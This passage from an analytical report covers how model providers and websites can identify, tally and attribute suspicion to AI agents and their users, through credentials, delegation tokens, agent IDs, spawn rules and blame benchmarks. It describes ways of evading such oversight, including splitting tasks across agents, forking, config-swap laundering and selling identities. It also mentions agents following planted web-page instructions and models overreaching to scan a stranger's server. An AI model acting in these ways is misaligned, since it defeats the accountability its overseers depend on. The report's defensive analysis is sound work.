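Tickets have a more serious drawback for a model provider, which can't review a user's suspicious prompts together if it can't tell which prompts came from the same user. Tickets suit a service that can recognise abuse from a single act, such as a forum that receives a threat. A provider looking for harmful tasks split into small pieces would do better to give each person a fixed number.

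Newer work aims to limit how much each person uses a service. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes credentials that allow a set number of visits, say 100. For each visit, the phone has to choose a number from 1 to 100 and combine it with the secret to make a tag. Tags made from different numbers look unrelated, but the 101st visit has to reuse a number, which produces a repeated tag that the service can detect. In a second design, the credential holds a balance of credits. The service deducts some for each request and returns the rest in a fresh credential that it won't recognise later. It could in principle deduct more for a suspicious request, so the balance would work like a tally of suspicion that counts down.

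A limit on each person's requests restrains volume even if nobody detects misuse. If each person could make 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 people for its busiest day. Moonshot's relay, which handled about 30,000 requests a day, would have needed 300 people, fewer than the 5,380 accounts it had. Honest people would reach the limit too, especially those who run agents, which can make hundreds of requests for one task.

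| Check | What the service learns | Does a new account clear the tally? | Can the service read one person's requests together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Who the person is | No, if it compares IDs | Yes |
| Liveness check alone | That a person was present | Yes | Only within one account |
| Fixed number for each service | That this is the same unnamed person | No | Yes |
| Blacklistable tickets | That the person is not on the blacklist | No | No |
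| Limited-use credential | That the person is within the limit | There is no tally, but the limit carries over | No |

All the anonymous systems depend on the issuer to stop people from registering twice, so somebody still has to check documents or faces at the start. The systems change who holds that information and what the AI provider can do with it.

### Who is shut out, and who gets around the checks

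Copies of identity documents are dangerous to keep. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, disclosed that attackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. Anthropic's arrangement with Persona keeps the images off Anthropic's systems, but a contractor can be breached too. An identity check also creates a record linking a name to private conversations, and a court or government can demand that record. Anonymous credentials help with both problems because one issuer can serve many providers and never sees the conversations, but they can't protect users who type their names into a conversation.

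Some honest people can't pass a check. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have only the temporary papers or digital IDs that Anthropic refuses. A provider can limit the harm by reserving checks for risky capabilities and for accounts that already have a high tally, which is roughly what Anthropic describes. It can also accept an alternative, such as the refundable deposit discussed earlier or a reference from a university. Every alternative gives attackers another route, so it should cost them about as much as buying an identity.

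Sold identities are a harder problem, because a ban deters people only if they value what they would lose. The villager who sells a verification for cash may never want to use Claude, so she would lose nothing she values if she were permanently banned. Brokers will look for people like her, and there are many of them. If the account were tied to a credential that also opens her bank account and email, she would be much less willing to hand over that credential, but she could keep it, complete the check herself, and hand over only the AI account. If she did want to use Claude years later, a stranger's tally would be recorded under her name.

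A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, does for an organisation what the villager does for a person. MiniMax used one to run its relay. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents, although international standards at the time required such checks.

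Ownership rules are meant to identify the people behind shell companies, but they have gaps. Under a 25% threshold, five partners who each own 20% could avoid being identified as owners, unless one of them also exercised substantial control. Egan and Heim pointed to a new requirement for companies registered in the US to report their owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, so an AI provider can't expect to find a shell company's owners in that register. The provider can treat a company as suspicious if it has no visible business and suddenly wants to make a million requests, and ask it for evidence of customers, staff or past work.

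Finally, people can avoid every check by using an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download. Someone who runs one on their own computer has no account, and nobody keeps a tally. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Honest people who don't want to show a passport and people whom a provider has banned can both switch to an open-weight model.

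How much this weakens the case for checks depends on what the person wants. The operators of the fake dating apps needed only fluent messages, which a three-month-old model can write as well as the newest one. For someone searching for unknown flaws in software, a three-month delay may give defenders time to find and repair them first. Distillers are the least able to switch, because they want answers from a model better than any that can be downloaded. A provider should therefore concentrate its checks on its newest models and most dangerous capabilities, and relax them once open-weight models can do the same things.

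Checks on compute would catch few of the people who switch. Running a downloaded model for one person's use takes at most a few servers, a tiny fraction of the computation at which Egan and Heim would start verifying customers' identities.

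## How can an agent's action be traced to the party behind it?

A model provider can ask its customers for user identifiers or passports. The owner of the scanned server has only an IP address, because the labels companies have designed for agents are sent in web requests and logins, and a port scan involves neither. The owner can complain to whoever holds the address. The software company could then match the time of the scan to a subagent and its user, but only if it had recorded which agent opened each outgoing connection.

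The owner can learn more if the subagent goes on to request a web page, because some services now sign their agents' requests.

### What a signature reveals

*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a bot can sign its requests to a website. The bot's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed location on its own domain. The bot signs each request with the private key, and the site uses the public key to confirm which service sent it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a standard format for these signed requests, including a header that helps the site find the public key.

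If the software company signed its agents' requests, the site could be sure they came from the company, even after the company changed its IP address. But the site still would not know which of the 200 users was responsible, so a tally against the signature would have the same weakness as one against the shared API key.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a general problem with agents. The "Hashed User ID" is a partial remedy. It lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). It would do for a website roughly what OpenAI's safety identifier does for a model provider, and presumably depends just as much on the honesty of the company that assigns it.

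A valid signature also doesn't show that a bot behaves well. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system that keeps checking whether verified bots follow sites' instructions, in effect keeping a tally against each bot. These instructions include files listing pages to avoid and error messages that mean a bot should slow down.

### An ID for each agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose labelling each agent instance. They compare the label to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up one plane's maintenance and incident history. An ID would consist of a unique identifier and information about the instance. For a first version, they suggest a document describing the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of the instances that created this one and those it created.

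The deployer, the organisation that runs the AI system for its users, would issue the ID. It could sign the ID so that nobody else could forge one in its name. It would also have to tie the ID to the instance's outputs, or an attacker could attach a valid ID to a different agent.

Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes scam phone calls through several subagents, perhaps run by different deployers. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the ancestor links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might get the same answer by tracing IP addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

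It is less clear who should issue the IDs in the running example, because the provider runs the model but the software company runs the agent. Chan and colleagues mostly leave such chains of deployers to future work. The company seems the better choice because it knows the user and its software starts the subagents, but it may want to hide its users' misconduct. Even if the issuer is honest, a user can break an ancestor link by manually copying the contents of one session into a new one.

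*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes an agent's ID from "identity binding", which means authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. Binding is needed because an AI agent is not a legal entity, so if an ID leads only to an agent, an injured party has nobody to sue. The paper stresses that the linked identity need not be public.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) criticises how companies have put such ideas into practice. Leading vendors of agent-identity software treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. They register every agent, bind it to a verified person or organisation, and let the operator audit what it does. The paper acknowledges that Chan and others recognised the privacy drawbacks, but argues that hardly anyone has explored large systems in which no business learns who is behind an agent and only a legally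 authorised authority can find out. It cites China's national identity layer for agents as an existing example.

A site could keep a tally under such a system if it received a lasting pseudonym for each party, as with the anonymous credentials described earlier. But users would have to trust the authorities, and Chan and colleagues list overreaching governments among the risks of agent IDs.

### Lending authority without lending a password

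People often let agents log in with the same passwords and keys they use themselves. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this makes it hard to establish who did what. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that an agent's actions then look identical to the person's in every log. Its members reported this problem at private equity firms, whose AI assistants had access to email and shared documents.

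Another standard, OAuth, lets people give ordinary apps access to their accounts without sharing passwords. When someone allows a calendar app to read their email, the app receives a token, a piece of data that grants limited access. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from an app to a service. But an agent may work overnight, when nobody is there to consent, and may hand tasks to other agents.

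*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends these standards by giving the user and the agent separate credentials. An identity provider issues a token that identifies the user, and a second token identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, is a signed grant that refers to both and states what the agent may do and for how long. A service checks the signatures, confirms that the grant matches this user and agent, and refuses any request beyond its limits.

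Suppose the user in the running example is a security tester who authorises the agent to test a client's server. If the subagent scans a stranger's server instead, the record of that authorisation is evidence that the subagent exceeded its instructions. If the user mistyped the client's address in the authorisation, the record points to the user's mistake. In both cases, the scan lacked the server owner's permission, because users can delegate only the authority they have.

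### A delegation chain as a token

*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An agent that impersonates a user gets a token that identifies only the user, so the service can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent.

Suppose a subagent needs a file from a client that accepts tokens from the software company's login server. The user logs in and receives a token about user 117. The lead agent sends the login server this token and another that identifies the agent, and gets back a token with user 117 as the subject and the lead agent as the actor. The subagent then makes a similar exchange. Apart from details such as the expiry time, its token contains:

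```
{
  "iss": "software-company",
  "aud": "client-file-store",
  "sub": "user-117",
  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent-5",
    "act": {
      "sub": "lead-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines are the issuer and the service that should accept the token. The third is the subject, whom the agents are working for. The outer "act" (for "actor") identifies the agent making the request, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the previous agent. A longer chain of agents would have more nested layers.

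Under the standard, a service may base its access decision only on the top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The file store can therefore refuse a request because of user 117, the software company or subagent 5, but not because of the lead agent's involvement.

In this token the root principal is user 117, a top-level entry, so the rule still allows the service to hold suspicion against the root. The rule protects agents in the middle of the chain. If a faulty lead agent keeps starting new subagents, the service can record each incident against the lead agent, but under the standard it can't use that record to refuse the next subagent. The service would have to block the user or the company, or ask the company to stop issuing tokens to that lead agent.

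The subject isn't always a useful identifier for the root principal. The standard allows it to be a pseudonym or an anonymous user, and suspicion can't accumulate if the subject changes with every token. If the agents run under one company-wide account, the subject may be the company. The login server also decides whether to include the actors.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking that chain as agents exchange one token for another. A service therefore has to trust the issuer's account of the chain. The paper proposes six formats, some of which let the recipient verify the chain cryptographically. The formats also differ in whether the recipient sees the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor.

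*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a stricter rule than the existing standard, requiring systems to validate every link in the delegation chain and forbidding agents to pass on more authority than they received. This would catch a subagent with permissions that the lead agent never had, but not a lead agent that misused valid permissions, because every link would pass the check.

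### What is in use and what is proposed

Standards bodies have made more progress on agents inside a company than on strangers' agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a NIST project to show companies how to identify their agents, link them to users and log what they do. The project's first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones the scanned site has to deal with.

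The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and in November the demonstration was still only planned. NIST has made more progress on protecting credentials, and in September it finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). Some newer tokens work only with a secret key held by the rightful owner, so a thief who copied one would also have to steal the key to use it.

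NIST says that businesses have little or no control over how agents acting for consumers identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the proposal for signed requests, and Meunier and Major published a version under the group's name on 1 September. The proposals for delegation chains have less backing. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) suggested a common way to describe agents that act across organisations, but it was an individual's draft, due to expire on 1 November. Companies are also working on their own schemes. In June, Montti (2026) reported in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that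 Google, Shopify and several browser makers support PACT, a Cloudflare protocol for deciding which agents to trust.

| Method | What the site can learn | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Who holds the address | In use everywhere |
| Signed web request | Which service sent the request | Some services use it, and the IETF is working on a standard |
| Hashed User ID | Which account is behind a shared agent | Announced in November |
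| OAuth token with actors | The user or a pseudonym, and the current agent | An established standard, but including actors is optional |
| Verifiable delegation chain | Some or all of the agents in between | Proposed |
| ID for each agent instance | The agent's history and its links to other agents | Proposed |

### Whose permission does a shopping agent need?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over these questions in public since November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Perplexity's browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon argued that the agent should identify itself and needed Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer has the customer's permission and needs no other. A lower court sided with Amazon and temporarily barred the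 agent from buying things on Amazon.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban Amazon had won against Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In their view, it is the user who accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). They also said that a ban would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

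Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Rijo's conclusion that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents goes too far, because a court deciding on a temporary ban only predicts who is likely to win the case. The ruling also concerns hacking law, which is separate from whether a site's own terms can require agents to identify themselves. Lifting a ban on Perplexity does not oblige Amazon to make its site work for Comet.

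If Amazon can't tell an agent from the customer using it, it will blame the customer for the agent's mistakes. This is a problem with holding suspicion against the customer's account, which Amazon can already see and which seems the natural choice if the customer is the visitor. Suppose a faulty update makes Comet place and cancel orders in 1,000 accounts. Without a label identifying the agent, Amazon sees 1,000 customers behaving strangely and may restrict them all. A label would let Amazon see that they were all using the same software, so it could pause the software's access and leave the customers free to shop for themselves. An honest agent's users can therefore benefit from the identification that Perplexity resisted.

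### When the wrongdoer leaves off the label

Wrongdoers can leave their requests unsigned, so how suspicious a site should be of an unsigned agent depends on how many honest agents sign. If 90% of honest agents signed their requests and no malicious ones did, a missing signature would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and would add 2.3 to a tally, about a third of the way to the threshold of 6.8 used earlier. The site should count a missing signature only once for each agent, because a second unsigned request from the same agent adds no new evidence.

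At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* signed its requests. If one honest agent in 30 signs and dishonest agents never do, a missing signature is very weak evidence of dishonesty. Its likelihood ratio is 30/29, which adds about 0.03 to the natural log-odds. The index counted products, so the signed share of traffic could be quite different. The site also has to recognise that an unsigned visitor is an agent.

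Chan and colleagues recommend that sites limit how fast agents without IDs can use a service, but still let them in. Sites could also let agents with IDs skip the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Such rewards would encourage honest operators to adopt IDs, and as more of them do, sites can infer more from a missing ID.

Signatures are hard to forge, but a wrongdoer can sign under a new identity, which needs only a free key and a domain name costing around $10 a year. The 112 identities in the earlier splitting example would cost about $1,120 a year. People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue IDs, so Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for them, modelled on one that gives websites free security certificates. This would be fair to honest hobbyists, but a free ID would be as easy to discard as a browser cookie.

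Even a genuine ID may lead to someone who can't or won't respond. The domain may belong to a shell company, or the deployer may ignore complaints. A signed grant is weak evidence of the user's intent if they approved it without reading it. NIST warns that agents which ask for permission too often train people to click "allow" by reflex.

A site has the most influence over a company that wants its agents to keep their access to the site. In the running example, the site could send the software company the time of the incident and the user's pseudonym, and count the incident against the company only if the company did nothing.

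### What a full chain gives away

A complete delegation chain may reveal far more than a site needs. If a law firm's agent hires a private investigator's agent to look up a property record, the records office can see from the full chain that the firm is investigating someone. An identifier that stays the same everywhere also lets sites combine their data on a user. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies tracking people across websites, and warn that long-running agents could reveal a great deal about their users' preferences.

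IDs can also lead to false accusations. An attacker who gets hold of someone else's ID can commit crimes under it, and the owner may lack the expertise to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

The formats proposed by Prasad and colleagues would let a company reveal only part of the chain. If the records office sees only the current agent, the law firm keeps its secret, but the office has only an identifier that may disappear when the task ends. The office could keep a better tally if it also received a pseudonym that the user keeps for all dealings with that office, as in the personhood credentials described earlier.

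The company that issues the tokens would keep the rest of the chain and disclose it under a court order. If blocked users seemed to keep returning under new pseudonyms, the site could count their flags against the company instead.

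## Should a copied or spawned agent inherit suspicion?

A delegation chain can show that eight subagents worked for one user, but it doesn't settle what should happen to an agent's tally of flags when it starts another agent. Spawning gives the new agent a subtask and usually an empty memory, while forking also copies the old agent's memory. If the new agent's tally starts at zero in either case, anyone can escape a tally by starting another agent.

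An agent instance may be the easiest identity to create and discard. Software can start one in seconds without registering it anywhere. The owner loses little by ending one, because they can save its instructions and memory and load them into a replacement.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. These figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of a database that the site had left open. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. It also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. If the site had counted flags separately for each agent and acted at ten, an owner with 88 agents could have collected 792 flags without any agent reaching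 the threshold.

Faking a good record can cost little more than getting a new name. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents and their ratings on public blockchains, has been running on Ethereum since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most identities registered under it were placeholders with no working agent. A single feedback record was enough to fake an agent's reputation, and cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the blockchain. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. At those prices, one fake rating for each of 112 agents would cost between $0.30 and $6.16 in total.

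### Four rules for a new agent

Suppose a provider acts when a tally reaches ten. A parent agent with six flags starts four children, and each child sets off three more. The provider could treat the parent's six flags in four ways:

| Rule | Tally at the start | Tally after the children's flags | Does it reach ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 0 for each child | 3 for each child | No |
| Copied tally | 6 for each child | 9 for each child | No |
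| Divided tally | 1.5 for each child | 4.5 for each child | No |
| Pooled at the root | 6 for the whole group | 18 for the whole group | Yes |

A fresh start makes splitting almost free, because each new agent can commit nine flagged acts.

Copying the tally is less strict than it looks, because an attacker can get around it by starting every child from a parent with no flags. It can also be harsh on honest users. If a parent with nine flags starts 400 harmless children and one in 20 sets off a false alarm, the provider will stop about 20 of them at their first flag.

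Dividing the tally rewards an agent for starting others. A parent with nine flags can start 90 children, each of which begins at 0.1.

Pooling counts each flag once, against the root principal. The 12 new flags bring the total to 18 whether four children or twelve triggered them, so an attacker gains nothing by starting more agents. The provider has to know which agents share a root. It can learn this from the account, from the ID that Claude Code attaches to all the work done for one prompt, or from delegation tokens. If someone spreads the agents over several accounts, the provider still needs to link those accounts.

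The parent's record can still help predict what a child will do. If the parent picked up a hidden instruction from a malicious web page and kept it in memory, a fork will have it too. A spawned subagent with an empty memory is less likely to have it, unless the parent passed it on with the task. The provider can use the parent's flags to decide which children to watch closely, and the pooled tally to decide when to limit the owner.

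### When 400 harmless agents look guilty

Pooling has the same weakness as any shared identifier, because false alarms from many harmless agents add up. Suppose a user runs 400 harmless subagents, and each averages 0.05 false alarms. Together they produce about 20 flags, twice the threshold of ten. If the false alarms are independent, this honest user will reach the threshold 99.5% of the time.

The provider should instead ask how far the total exceeds what that amount of work normally produces. Four hundred subagents normally produce 20 flags, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). If the provider acts at three standard deviations above normal, the threshold is 34 flags, which an honest user will reach about once in 370 times. The parent and its four children would normally produce only 0.25 flags between them, so their 18 are far above normal. The provider should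 keep ten flags as a minimum, however, because three standard deviations above 0.25 is less than two flags.

The normal total of flags should depend on the amount of work, not the number of agents. Otherwise, an attacker could gain an allowance of 20 flags by starting 400 idle subagents. The total should also be based on comparable customers, because a wrongdoer judged against their own history would be allowed more flags after every month of misuse.

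Even with this correction, a very large user can hide more flagged acts. If someone adds 18 flagged acts to the work of 400 subagents, the total will reach the threshold of 34 about 84% of the time. With 4,000 subagents, the normal total is 200 and the threshold is 243, so adding the same 18 acts will reach it only about 4% of the time. The provider can address this by also pooling the flags from each task, because 18 flags from one prompt and five agents stand out however much other work the user is running.

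Copies of one agent also tend to make the same mistakes, so a single harmless instruction could produce 400 flags in a minute. As with repeated connection attempts, the provider should count these flags as roughly one piece of evidence.

### Can the provider find the agent responsible?

Pooling holds a whole group responsible for what one agent did, so a provider might prefer to find that agent and act against it alone. In the running example, the company's log may show which subagent sent the scan, but it is harder to tell which agent caused it, because the lead agent may have passed on the wrong address.

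Researchers have studied this problem mostly with ordinary failures, such as wrong answers. The Who&When benchmark (2025) contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents, and experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They defined the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) reports the best step accuracy among the 11 methods compared. Its method traces information back from the final mistake, selects up to four suspicious steps, and has a model judge whether correcting each one would have led to success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a newer benchmark that records what each agent received as well as what it wrote.

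| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 runs of a hand-built system | Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| | A model reads the whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, 126 runs of generated systems | Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| | A model reads the whole log at once | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
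| TraceElephant, 220 runs | An agent searches the log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| | The agent can also rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Newer models still often fail to name the right step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 126 generated runs, with long steps truncated. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45.2% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45.2% to 50.0%.

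Better records help more. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for agents and from 30% to 17% for steps. A company that logs only what its agents wrote often won't be able to work out why one of them scanned a server.

Blame is hard to assign partly because people define the culprit differently. Suppose the lead agent copies an address wrongly, a checking agent fails to notice, and a subagent scans the wrong server. Under Who&When's definition, the culprit is the lead agent, because its error came first. Under TraceElephant's, it is the checking agent, because the run could still have been saved until that agent missed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts can reasonably blame different steps, and scores methods against several experts' views.

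Some high scores are also misleading. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, has 12,326 failed runs that its developers made by planting errors partway through successful runs. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple classifier could pick out the planted step in 95 to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems. It scored each step without comparing it with the others, so it must have detected traces of the planting. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% on one of those systems. Models that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when ordinary reasoning followed the planted error.

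Another benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a model can name every faulty agent in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent in the conversation scored 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

A provider that assigned suspicion to individual agents on this evidence would accuse the wrong one about a third of the time. This does little harm if all the agents have the same owner, because every flag reaches the same root. It matters more when three companies' agents work together. If one company's agent causes 15 failures and the provider identifies it two-thirds of the time, that company gets ten flags and its two innocent partners get about 2.5 each. A company that worked with four such wrongdoers could reach ten flags without doing anything wrong. When the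 provider can't tell which company's agent was at fault, it should give each company only a fraction of a flag and ask for their logs.

### Does reputation make sense for an agent?

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) object to keeping any reputation for an agent, however the provider calculates it. They start from human reputation, where others observe and record what someone does, then reward or punish that person, who therefore has a reason to behave better. They argue that this requires people to keep the same identity, behave fairly consistently, deal with one another repeatedly and remember what happened. Others must be able to see the behaviour and learn from its consequences. A bad reputation must also harm the person who has it, and a new identity must be hard to get.

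Their second premise is that language-model agents do not meet these conditions. An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory while keeping its name, and a new prompt alone can make it behave very differently. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it learns nothing lasting from punishment. An agent that reads in its context that it has been punished may write a convincing apology, but it loses that information when the context resets. If a provider deletes the agent, the operator can start an identical one in seconds.

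Hu and colleagues conclude that rules should bind agents' behaviour in advance. They would tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, prompt, tools and memory. A monitor would check the agent's actions against a declared specification and automatically restrict or stop the agent if it deviated.

Their description of agents is largely right, and a good reason not to rely on a tally held against one instance. But a sanction can still affect an agent's owner. In the running example, the user and the company have something to lose, although the subagent doesn't. A ban on the owner also prevents misuse even if nobody learns from it, as long as it stops the owner from starting a replacement agent.

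Hu and colleagues accept this reply for today's services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the top of the chain may take the blame for something they barely understood or controlled. There may eventually be agents with no operator, such as abandoned ones that keep running or ones that pay their own costs from a cryptocurrency wallet. Hu and colleagues think the web is moving in this direction and cite blockchain agents that already control their own wallets.

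How soon that happens matters a great deal to their argument. Moltbook's agents looked like an independent society, but the database listed their owners. That doesn't show how closely the owners supervised them, but it means a penalty could have been imposed on the owners.

An agent without an owner still needs computing power. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AIs run and humans own. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that agents would hold their computing resources through such a corporation, so the law could confiscate those resources. Hu and colleagues answer that this doesn't make the agent itself accountable. But a model provider doesn't need the agent to be accountable, because it can close the account that pays for the agent's requests. If the agent runs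 an open-weight model on a rented server, the company that rents out the server can do the same.

Hu and colleagues also say that no reputation system for agents can resist Sybil attacks. But Cheng and Friedman's theorem, which they cite, doesn't apply to a provider that trusts established, paying owners more than newcomers.

Rules that bind agents in advance are valuable, particularly limits on which servers an agent may contact. Such a limit could have prevented the scan, whereas a tally only lets the provider respond afterward. But the provider would still need a pooled tally, because eight subagents could each follow their own specifications while together completing a harmful task.

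### Agents that change hands or change parts

Holding suspicion against the owner is less straightforward when the owner changes. Suppose the user in the running example forks the agent and gives the copy to a client, who runs it under the client's own account. The earlier flags should stay with the user, and the client should answer for whatever the copy does from then on. If the flags moved with the copy, the client would answer for acts it had no part in, and the user could clear a bad record by giving agents away.

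The provider may still want to warn the client and watch the copy for a while. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, and any copy made after such an attack would contain them. The provider should also check that the client and the user are different people, because the user could have opened the second account.

Merging agents can cause the provider to count the same flags twice. Suppose the provider in the earlier example copied the parent's six flags to each of the four children, and two of those children now have nine flags each. If their owner merges their memories and the provider adds the two tallies, the result is 18. The correct total is 12, because both tallies include the parent's six flags. The provider can avoid this error by storing each flag as a separate record and removing duplicates when it combines the lists. If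 the two agents had different owners, each owner should keep their own agent's flags from before the merger, and whoever runs the merged agent should answer for what it does next.

Permissions need a different rule from suspicion. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes that a forked or merged agent get a new identity and new keys, without its parents' credentials or permissions by default. This prevents someone from turning one trusted agent into a hundred. But if the new agent didn't inherit suspicion either, any suspected agent could escape it by forking.

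An owner can also keep an agent's name while replacing its model, prompt, tools or memory. Hu and colleagues call this "config-swap laundering", and would reset the agent's reputation after any such change. That makes sense for trust, since a hundred good jobs by one model are weak evidence about its replacement. But the owner's tally of suspicion should survive the change, because otherwise a wrongdoer could clear it by changing one word of the prompt. If the owner replaced a faulty model to fix the problem, the provider can watch the agent less closely once it has behaved well for a while.

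Agent identities that people can sell are harder to handle, because a trusted name may be worth most to someone who plans to abuse it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how an agent with a good reputation can either keep earning from it or cheat once, lose it and pay to build a new identity. Suppose the reputation will earn its owner $500 and a replacement costs $50. Cheating is profitable only if it brings in more than $550. But a fraudster who can steal $5,000 with the name can offer the owner $1,000 for it, and both will profit.

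A provider can make the name less valuable to a fraudster by resetting its earned trust when the name changes owners. The seller's flags should stay with the seller, as they do when the name is given away. Algorithmic corporations would make sales easier to notice, because the proposal requires them to disclose their human owners and publicly record changes of ownership.

Honest buyers would have a reason to report a purchase, because until they do, the seller's flags count against them. Fraudsters would keep quiet to preserve the trust they had paid for, so the provider has to look for unreported sales. If an agent's payment card, login location and type of work all change at once, that would be a strong sign of a sale, but it could also mean that someone has stolen the agent. Moltbook's open database exposed every agent's API key, so a stranger could have posted as an agent with more than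 500,000 points of "karma", the site's measure of reputation. The provider should pause the agent and contact the registered owner before deciding whose tally should include the new flags.

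## Is an agent's misconduct evidence against its user, its model or someone else?

Pooling flags against an agent's owner stops the owner from escaping them by starting new agents, but it can also cast suspicion on an owner who did nothing wrong. An agent might run the same command to scan a stranger's server because its user wanted an attack, because it obeyed instructions an outsider planted in a web page, because the model went further than anyone asked, or because somebody mistyped an address.

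### Four explanations for one scan

Bayes's rule can divide the suspicion among these explanations. The provider takes how common each one is before the scan (its prior) and multiplies it by the chance that it would lead to a scan (its likelihood). Each explanation's share of the total is its probability after the scan, called its posterior. With invented but plausible numbers for the running example, the calculation looks like this:

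| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a scan | Scans per 10,000 tasks | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user intended an attack | 0.001 | 0.5 | 5 | 33% |
| The agent followed planted instructions | 0.002 | 0.2 | 4 | 27% |
| The model overreached | 0.005 | 0.1 | 5 | 33% |
| Innocent accident | 0.992 | 0.0001 | 1 | 7% |

The scan raises the probability that the user meant harm from 0.1% to 33%, so the provider has good reason to look more closely. But recording a full flag against the user would overstate that probability, and about a third of a flag would be right.

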